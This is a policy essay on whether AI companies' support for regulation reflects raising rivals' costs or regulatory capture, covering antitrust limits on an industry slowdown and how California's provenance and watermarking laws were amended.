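In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the development of AI models above a certain level of ability and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and led the field. A licensing requirement is hardest for companies that have not yet reached the frontier, because they must pay for a license before they have the sales to cover it. At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM, which was not competing at the frontier, opposed a new agency and favored rules on particular uses of AI.

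This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, though not perfectly. Altman also told the senators that new rules should not slow down small companies and open-source projects, so the burden would have fallen on the few firms trying to catch up with OpenAI. The license would also have delayed OpenAI's own new models, which is expensive for a large developer.

OpenAI did not keep campaigning for licensing either. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Competitors had caught up by then, so if OpenAI had valued licensing mainly as a barrier, it would have had more reason to support it. The change can still fit the theory, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that January and an American license requirement would not have applied to it. But OpenAI may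 simply have found that it disliked waiting for permission once a real regulator became a possibility.

Most recent AI safety bills exempt small developers, so they are a poor way to raise startups' costs. In the last row of the table, the rule adds 5 to A's unit cost and exempts B, so A loses 122 and B gains 69. A frontier developer that supports such a bill is raising its own costs relative to every exempt company. But the exemption may not last. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many more models, including some from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Companies could support a threshold for that reason, but they would have to count on lawmakers never raising it.

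The theory still applies when the rival is another frontier developer, because companies differ in how much of the required work they already do. A bill can easily cost one of them more than twice what it costs another. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly requires safety plans of a kind the company already published. But writing a plan is a fixed cost of perhaps a few million dollars. It does not change the price of anyone's model, and no frontier developer would quit the market over it, so raising rivals' costs is a weak explanation for Anthropic's support. It would better explain support for a rule that made developers hold back a model until its safeguards met a standard, if the supporter's safeguards were ready and a rival's were not.

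Developers of open-weight models are the most exposed rivals. They often cannot supervise how their models are used after release. They also cannot guarantee their safeguards because, as Ball points out, anyone who has the trained parameters can remove those safeguards, frequently with little computing power. A rule requiring developers to monitor use or guarantee safeguards would add a moderate cost for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but it could amount to a ban on open-weight releases. A company with closed models would gain from that rule, whatever its reasons for supporting it.

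Cheap open-weight models from abroad weaken the theory at a different step, because they limit how far the price can rise. Suppose that customers in the two-firm example can always get an equally good foreign model for 60, and that the rule does not cover it. When the rule adds 2 to A's unit cost and 10 to B's, the price stays at 60. On 22 units, A then earns 396 instead of the 484 it earned when the price could rise to 64, and slightly less than it earned with no rule. A can gain from the rule only by picking up more of the customers that B loses, and some of those will go to the foreign model. An American company that wants a rule to burden its rivals therefore also needs the rule to cover foreign models, or needs customers who refuse to use them.

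President Trump and his FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, have given conflicting accounts of how regulation would affect leading AI companies. Ferguson said in September 2026 that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry" that protect them from challengers, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and named no company. The same month, Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Whether a rule protects the leading companies or ruins them depends on how much it costs them compared with their rivals, and neither man gave any figures.

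### Lobbying together and agreeing together

American companies may lobby together for laws that hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court settled this in two cases involving attempts to raise rivals' costs. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hamper truckers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the source of Salop and Scheffman's wage contract example, large coal companies and the miners' union had asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to a federal power agency, which small mines would struggle to pay. The Court held that jointly trying to influence public officials does not break antitrust law, even if the purpose is to eliminate competition.

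If OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same bill solely to burden a third company, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect them from antitrust liability. The doctrine covers real attempts to persuade the government, but not a sham, such as a string of baseless legal objections meant only to tie up a competitor in proceedings. It may not cover lobbying of private bodies either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. The Supreme Court refused them immunity. AI companies that write an industry safety standard among themselves are in a similar position.

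The doctrine also does not protect an agreement about what the companies will do in the market. Such an agreement can be profitable without any rule. If A and B each agree to sell 15 units instead of 20, the price rises from 60 to 70 and each earns 450 instead of 400. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn price-fixing and limits on output without hearing any justification.

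A joint pause in AI development looks like a limit on output, which can raise antitrust concerns. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the problem after Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) finds little risk when each company decides for itself under public pressure, since there is no agreement. The risk is higher if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, and highest if the companies formally agree to pause. Features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove an agreement in court.

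Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but he thinks a company's lawyers would worry about years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

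### The September 2026 lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They trace the agreement to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

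The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption, so they must show that the companies agreed among themselves. That looks difficult on the public record. The July statement was addressed to governments, so the petitioning doctrine probably protects it. Agreeing in public that slower progress would be wise is different from agreeing how much to slow down and when, and courts do not treat similar behavior by competitors as proof of a deal.

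Some of what followed is legally riskier for the companies. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety conversations between companies, but Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Within days OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A court weighing the benefits and harms would probably allow companies to share research on safeguards, but it might not allow them to agree on release dates.

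Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that binds every company equally can preserve the leader's position, much as the advertising limits did for Marlboro, but it also costs the leader the sales that better models would have brought. The lawsuit does not depend on which effect is larger, because an agreement can be illegal even if it loses the companies money.

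Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the enforcement agencies. One recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

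A statute would solve the companies' legal problem. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop at a specified level of ability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. A company that wants everyone to slow down therefore has a reason to ask for a law, whether it is worried about catastrophe or about its competitors. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. The subscribers' lawsuit does not challenge the proposals or those steps.

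## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

Officials who call the AI companies' requests for legislation "moat-digging" are accusing them of regulatory capture. People use that term for almost any rule that a company likes. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, complained that the term is much abused and called for more rigor.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) give a tighter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies of American regulators. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly directs a law, or the way officials apply it, away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

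Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and it may fail or may improve the rule. A company that persuades lawmakers to fix an unworkable deadline has lobbied successfully, but this is not regulatory capture.

Reliance on expertise can also look like capture. Officials who regulate a complex technology need information that only companies have, so their rules may lean toward the industry even when they are trying to serve the public. According to Moss and Carpenter in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that such rules can still be better for the public than a ban or no rule at all. Tai's model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality* likewise distinguishes influence that only extracts favors from influence that also gives officials useful information.

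A company may agree with a rule on the merits. If it supports a safety law because it thinks the law will prevent accidents, and the law does, both the company and the public get what they wanted.

### Theories of who gets what

In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and politicians supply these favors in return for votes and money. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits from the 1930s, and found stricter limits where trucks competed most directly with railroads. Customers pay for such favors, but each customer loses too little to organize against them, a problem that Mancur Olson had analyzed in 1965.

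Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler and Olson to AI. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any statute written specifically for their technology, and he would rather leave AI to the general law of injury, contract and fraud. But companies facing a strict new rule also have a concentrated interest in blocking it, so a legislature that does nothing may be giving the best-organized lobby what it wants.

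Sam Peltzman corrected Stigler in 1976. A regulator who gave the industry everything would lose the support of everyone else, so regulators balance several groups. In Peltzman's model the regulator chooses a price, p, to maximize political support, M, which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, π. At the best price

−Mₚ / M_π = dπ/dp

where Mₚ is the change in support from a slightly higher price and M_π the change from a slightly higher profit. The left side is positive, so a further price increase would still raise profit. The regulator therefore stops short of the price that a monopolist would charge.

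In the market from the earlier two-firm example, the price is 100 − Q and each unit costs 40. A monopolist would charge 70 and earn 900. A regulator that maximises political support, measured as industry profit plus half of consumer surplus, would set a price of 60, and the industry would earn 800. If consumer surplus counted as much as profit, the price would fall to 40 and the industry would earn nothing. An industry that gets much of what it wants may therefore be just one of several groups the regulator is trying to keep happy.

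In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the Sunday trade. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers profited without having to defend it. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cast people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI startups, so he had money at stake too. Yandle's theory explains how a law finds enough supporters, but it doesn't show whether the law is good policy.

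Companies can also gain influence by supplying too much information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, used the term "information capture" in 2010 for cases in which companies send an agency so much technical material that officials struggle to sort it and less wealthy groups cannot keep up.

### What a finding of capture requires

Carpenter and Moss object that scholars have often accepted a plausible story as proof of capture. A favorite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, writing that the commission it had created could be "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and does not show that the commission ever favored the railroads.

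Another supposed classic case of capture dates from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Existing stations benefited, so later writers inferred that they had arranged it. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure, and every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Philip Wallach, in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls it exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case satisfies it without controversy, but they think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which controlled airline fares and routes, comes closest.

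Even a captured rule may be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter let B stand for a rule's benefits, K for its costs, C for the loss due to capture, and η for the smallest net benefit that would justify the rule. Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η

and weak if the rule still clears the cutoff. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of zero, a capture loss of 3 leaves a net benefit of 3, so reform makes more sense than repeal. A loss of 7 leaves the public worse off than with no rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

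They also think that industries now press for weaker rules more often than for barriers against newcomers. They call capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture". A checklist for recognising capture in AI regulation has to cover both weaker rules and barriers against newcomers.

| What to establish | Evidence that counts | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The public interest: what the rule was meant to achieve | A goal set out in a statute or an independent report before companies began lobbying | The accuser's own preferences |
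| The departure: how the rule came to fall short | A duty dropped, an exemption widened, a law left unenforced, or a barrier that adds no protection | The fact that some company benefits |
| The industry's part: what it did to cause the departure | Drafts, letters or meetings that connect a company to the change, and no better explanation | A company's support, spending or hiring on its own |

The public interest is the hardest thing to establish for AI. On ProMarket, the University of Chicago Stigler Center's site, Carpenter recommends using enacted statutes as the measure. That works when an agency strays from the law it is supposed to apply, but not when the statute itself is the suspected product of capture, as in most disputes over AI so far.

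Experts do not agree on the goals of AI regulation either. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Together, the experts named 14 public-interest goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, encouraging beneficial uses in seven, and innovation in three. An exemption for small developers could look like good policy to someone who puts innovation first and like capture to someone who puts preventing harm first.

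### How AI companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
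| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by claiming that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. A company's own safety policy can also become the model for a law before legislators have considered alternatives. Job moves between government and industry can bring influence too. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

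Most interviewees nevertheless thought that nobody had yet captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried more about weak or no regulation than about strict rules that protect large companies. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that AI companies were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not commercialized their products successfully, a reason that no longer applies. Another thought that such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

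The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed people had noticed, but they do not measure influence. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before any American state had passed a safety law for frontier developers, so nobody could compare a finished law with what companies had asked for.

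In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine companies' public arguments and describe two ways that safety and privacy technology can reduce the burden of law. A company can use the technology to take an activity outside an existing rule, for instance by arguing that privacy law does not apply to encrypted data. It can also use the technology to influence future rules.

Model evaluations are Yew and Judge's main example of influence on future rules. Companies publish safety policies under which a certain test result triggers stronger safeguards, and they describe the tests as rigorous. They also tell lawmakers that the science of testing is young. OpenAI said this in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic, in a 2024 letter on SB 1047, gave it as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". According to Yew and Judge, the two claims support each other,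 because the tests seem good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature for binding rules.

The claims are compatible, though. A company can revise an imperfect test next month, while a legislature may take years to correct one written into law. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques are ineffective or try to show that the argument changed any official's mind.

The EU's AI Act shows one possible sign of regulatory capture. Google asked in 2021 for the Act to leave out open-source software, and the final text exempts many open-source systems. But independent programmers and researchers also wanted an exemption, and they could have persuaded lawmakers without Google's help.

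Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for Wagner's information capture in comments that US federal agencies receive when they propose rules or ask for advice. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. They then compared types of commenters, holding comment length constant.

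Businesses cited less evidence than every other type of commenter except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses relied mainly on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. Organizations that often cited themselves came from every sector except government, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations.

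Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone show little sign of information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but they are a rough measure of what Wagner described. Her theory is about volume, and holding length constant removes part of it. A company can also overwhelm officials with its own technical data without citing anyone. The study excluded supplementary attachments, which might contain some of that material, and did not test whether the agencies acted on what they received. Tran and colleagues summarize research on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

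Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, conclude that AI companies' control of the debate and of regulation threatens the rule of law. They searched news coverage of major AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The patterns are evidence of what the industry did, but these methods can fail, since a company might fund researchers, hire former officials and still lose the vote on a bill.

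### David Sacks and Anthropic

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, published an essay about why he was both hopeful and afraid of AI. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

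Amodei replied in a statement on October 21. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard and had backed California's SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that spares smaller companies, and that damaging startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

Sacks did establish one item on the checklist, that Anthropic had acted. It had publicly endorsed SB 53 the month before. But the state frenzy he described included hundreds of bills on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, and endorsing one bill does not explain the others. SB 53 also drew on a report by academic experts, whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

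The claim that SB 53 harms startups is even weaker. The law's thresholds exempt almost every startup, and a company that wanted to burden newcomers would probably not have proposed one of them.

Amodei's point about customers only partly answers Sacks. Startups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but a startup that trains its own model, or builds on a free open-weight one, competes with Anthropic or sends it no business. Rules that burdened open-weight models could harm those startups and help Anthropic. SB 53 does little of this, so Sacks would have needed to name another bill to make his case.

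The two men also disagreed about the public interest. Sacks prioritised speed and a lighter burden on new companies, while Anthropic prioritised preventing catastrophes. Neither view is evidence of capture. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that serve the accuser's own business, and Sacks is a technology investor.

If SB 53 is a captured law, the capture was more likely corrosive, meaning it weakened the law, because legislators lowered the maximum penalty and let developers revise their own safety plans. Showing this under the checklist would require evidence that companies obtained those concessions and that a stricter law would have served the public better. The lower penalty alone proves neither, since lawmakers may have wanted to avoid another veto.

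### How often technology firms seek barriers

Ball argues that technology companies have lobbied remarkably rarely for rules that would protect them from competitors, and that they more often exploit existing rules. The same paper argues against a central AI regulator, partly on grounds of political economy, and proposes private certifiers instead, so he is not making this claim to defend government regulation.

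Much of the evidence supports his view. Moss and Carpenter see the same tendency across industries, and few of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about barriers. OpenAI's short-lived 2023 licensing proposal is one exception. Another came in 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that internet platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, but many smaller sites did not.

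Ball's argument also covers only one kind of capture. A company that never asks for a barrier may still get a weaker duty or a gap in enforcement, and both would count under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The rarity of public requests for barriers is weaker evidence than it seems, because an executive who wants to keep competitors out is unlikely to say so in a letter to a senator.

### When a company agrees on the merits

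A company may support a rule because its leaders think the rule is right. Many people at frontier developers worried about dangerous AI before there was any market share to protect. A company may also oppose a rule with a good purpose because the text is vague, demands tests that nobody knows how to perform, or punishes developers for things they cannot control. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies fully agreed that public health and safety should be a priority. Another thought that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them.

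Either motive would lead a company to support a cheap rule that it already follows, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of its motive. Support is most informative when a rule costs the supporter at least as much as its competitors, because a desire to raise rivals' costs is then a poor explanation.

Such support would be even more convincing if the rule could block the company's own models or expose it to large damages. It would not prove that the company was selfless, since it might expect to win cautious customers or head off a harsher law. Philip Morris, for example, accepted the largest share of the FDA's fees and had several commercial reasons to do so.

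Timing also helps in recognising capture. A company's beliefs about danger should not change just because it moves from second place to first, or because a competitor releases a cheaper model. OpenAI's change of mind on licensing is hard to interpret because its lead and the prospect of a real regulator had both changed by then.

A company's private requests should match its public statements. Wei and colleagues write, citing press reports, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Such a gap is some evidence of insincerity, although a company can honestly support regulation in general and dislike a particular draft. Anthropic's 2026 draft of a federal bill is more useful than an endorsement because it shows which duties the company would choose for itself and which it would leave out.

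A complaint about drafting is the easiest to check, because lawmakers can fix the draft. A company that objected only to the wording should then soften its position, as Anthropic did on SB 1047 after amendments. A company that gets the changes it asked for and then finds a new objection probably disliked the rule itself. It also matters which changes a company requests, since a clearer definition helps everyone who has to obey the law, while an exemption that fits a single company's product mainly helps that company.

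Sincerity does not rule out capture, however. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company can support people whose convictions already match the company's interests, without paying anyone to change their mind. A policy director may believe every word of a letter to the legislature, and the company may have hired that director because of those beliefs. Moss and Carpenter also describe "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that following it serves the public. Nobody is lying in that case, so the best evidence of capture is the rule's effect.

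## Labelling and provenance rules

AI companies have backed provenance rules more openly than almost any other kind of AI rule. California and the EU now have such rules in force, and lawmakers in both places published several drafts, which show what changed before companies gave their support. People often use "labelling" for two duties that the law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes. Marking embeds a hidden signal in the content for software to detect, while labelling puts a notice where a person will see it.

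### How marks work and how they fail

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When an image generator that uses C2PA makes a picture, it writes a record of which tool made the picture and when. The record includes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture's data. The generator signs the record with a key that only its company holds. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with a matching public key. If both checks succeed, the record came from that company and nobody has changed the file since.

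Anyone can delete a picture's provenance record, which leaves an ordinary picture with nothing to check. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploading a picture, resizing it, changing its format or taking a screenshot can also remove the record by accident. Even when the record survives, its signature shows who signed the file, not whether the content is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

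An invisible watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. For images, software changes the pixels in a pattern too slight for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. Google's version is called SynthID.

Text has no spare pixels to change. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed marking it through the choice of words. Before the model picks each word, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a favored half and an unfavored half, and the model leans slightly towards the favored half. A detector that knows the rule counts the favored words. If a text has T words, of which G are favored, the detector calculates

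z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose the model picks a favored word 65% of the time. A 200-word text then contains 130 of them, and z is 4.2. Ordinary text would reach that count by luck less than once in 50,000 tries. A 40-word text contains 26 favored words, z is only 1.9, and ordinary text would get there about once in 25 tries. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide to obeying its marking rules, exempt very short text and require a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

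People can remove watermarks and fake them. Industry associations argued in 2024 that University of Maryland researchers had broken every available watermarking method and had put false watermarks into real images, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes an easy forgery, in which someone makes a real photograph look fake by running it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. Users of an open-weight model may be able to remove the watermarking step. In an early release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, this meant disabling one line of code.

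Visible labels need no special software, but anyone can crop them out. Labels can also mislead people even when they work. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's main labelling law, warned that people will assume unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not that is true.

Detection tools come in two types. A verification tool reads only marks it already knows, so a company's tool finding none of that company's marks in a picture does not prove the picture is real. A classifier looks for statistical traces of AI in unmarked content, and it sometimes flags human work as AI-generated and sometimes misses AI-generated work.

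### How AB 3211 won over Microsoft and Adobe

In April 2024 BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, called California's AB 3211 "unworkable". TechNet opposed the April version too. In *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), TechNet agreed with the aim of building trust in online content but argued that the bill required things that were technically impossible. By late August, Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI supported the bill.

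Lawmakers amended AB 3211 on June 10, June 24, August 22 and August 23, according to the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). The Senate committee's analysis shows that the June 10 text was still very demanding. AGORA's *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024) reproduces the narrower text that followed.

| | June 10 text | Final text |
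|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Mark that AI providers must use | An invisible watermark, as hard to remove as possible | Metadata, watermark or fingerprint, if difficult to remove |
| Chatbots | Must tell users that they produce synthetic content and get consent | No duty |
| Platforms covered | More than 1 million California users a year | More than 2 million California users a month |
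| Platforms' main duty | Detect and label AI content, even if it has no mark | Label what the marks show, and label the rest "unknown provenance" |
| Yearly risk report | From AI providers and platforms, with an outside audit | From platforms only, with no audit |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 |
| Start | From February 2025 | July 2026 |

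For a firm with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation fell from $1 billion to $100,000. The bill's author, Buffy Wicks, had already agreed in June to lower it, after committee staff called the original penalties "extremely excessive".

The removal of text watermarking from the bill probably mattered most to OpenAI. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a competitor didn't. The final bill did not require watermarks on text, ChatGPT's main product. OpenAI had been adding C2PA metadata to images since early 2024, and the final bill accepted metadata. OpenAI's letter of support, as Reuters quoted it, was about "photorealistic AI-generated content". Reuters did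 not give the letter's date, so OpenAI may have written it before the last amendments.

If OpenAI had wanted to raise its rivals' costs, it would have had reason to support the earlier version of the bill, which required watermarks on text. OpenAI already had a working system, and the requirement would have stopped most competitors from offering unmarked text. But its support became public only after text was removed from the bill. OpenAI more likely wanted to avoid costs to itself, especially since students and office workers could still have switched to open-weight models without a watermark.

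Microsoft's support fits the cost explanation too, although the company would have had duties as a platform because it owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing. LinkedIn had started showing C2PA information on images in May 2024. Adobe helped found the coalition and sells editing software that attaches C2PA records.

The amendments look a little like corrosive capture, which weakens a rule. TechNet and its allies asked lawmakers to delete the references to text watermarking, and lawmakers did. But the request had a good technical basis, although the associations overstated it. They wrote that no program could watermark text, but Google had announced one the month before. People with no stake in ChatGPT also disliked the earlier drafts. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*, Ball sympathized with the bill's goals but found it poorly drafted and in some ways excessive. Oakland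 Privacy, a civil-liberties group, opposed the June text and asked Wicks to concentrate on especially harmful content.

The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0, but the full Senate never voted on it. On August 31, the last day of the session, Senator Lena Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file. She routinely made such requests as majority leader, so this one does not show who wanted to stop the bill. Five days earlier, TechNet and three other associations had written to oppose it on behalf of platforms and camera makers, which still had duties under the amended bill. Their opposition may have stopped the bill, but nobody has published an explanation.

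### What California enacted

In September 2024 Newsom signed SB 942, a narrower bill by Becker. It covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users and applied only to images, video and audio. Providers had to embed a hidden mark with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They also had to offer a free detection tool and give users the option of adding a visible label. SB 942 placed no duties on social media platforms or camera makers, and the video game industry won an exemption for its products.

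Fines are up to $5,000 per violation, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). The law counts each day as a separate violation, so one that lasts a year could cost about $1.8 million. That is 0.009% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion and 3.7% for one that takes in $50 million.

In 2025 Wicks revived the duties on other businesses with AB 853. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes requirements for large platforms, makers of recording devices, and websites that host AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the hosting rule covers sites that let Californians download a system's code or trained parameters, so it applies to open-weight models. AB 853 also delayed the start of SB 942 from January to August 2, 2026, to match the EU.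 Large platforms must let users inspect provenance information from January 1, 2027, and new recording devices must offer to embed it from 2028.

AB 853 allowed users to download content from platforms, and copyright owners, who don't appear in the usual lists of the law's opponents, complained privately about piracy. In 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered a bill to fix this, and amended it so that users could download only the provenance data. Nobody had filed a formal position on that bill, although the copyright owners' complaints had prompted it.

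Becker then rewrote his law in SB 1000. The bill had no registered opponents at its June 2026 hearing. TechNet registered "support if amended" and praised the choice of hidden marks over visible labels, which it called unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group that had sponsored AB 3211, also registered "support if amended", but it objected to removing the visible option, which it considered the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. Lawmakers sided with TechNet on this point.

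SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the million-user threshold, so even the smallest provider of a publicly available system must now comply. This gives large companies that already mark their output an advantage over smaller competitors, but the civic groups welcomed the change, and no public document shows that large developers asked for it. The law also reduces the fixed cost of compliance by letting providers send users to someone else's verification tool.

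TechNet had complained that developers would have to police the businesses that license their models. The final law requires a developer to act only when it knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, and does not require it to monitor licensees. The developer then has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee, which has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

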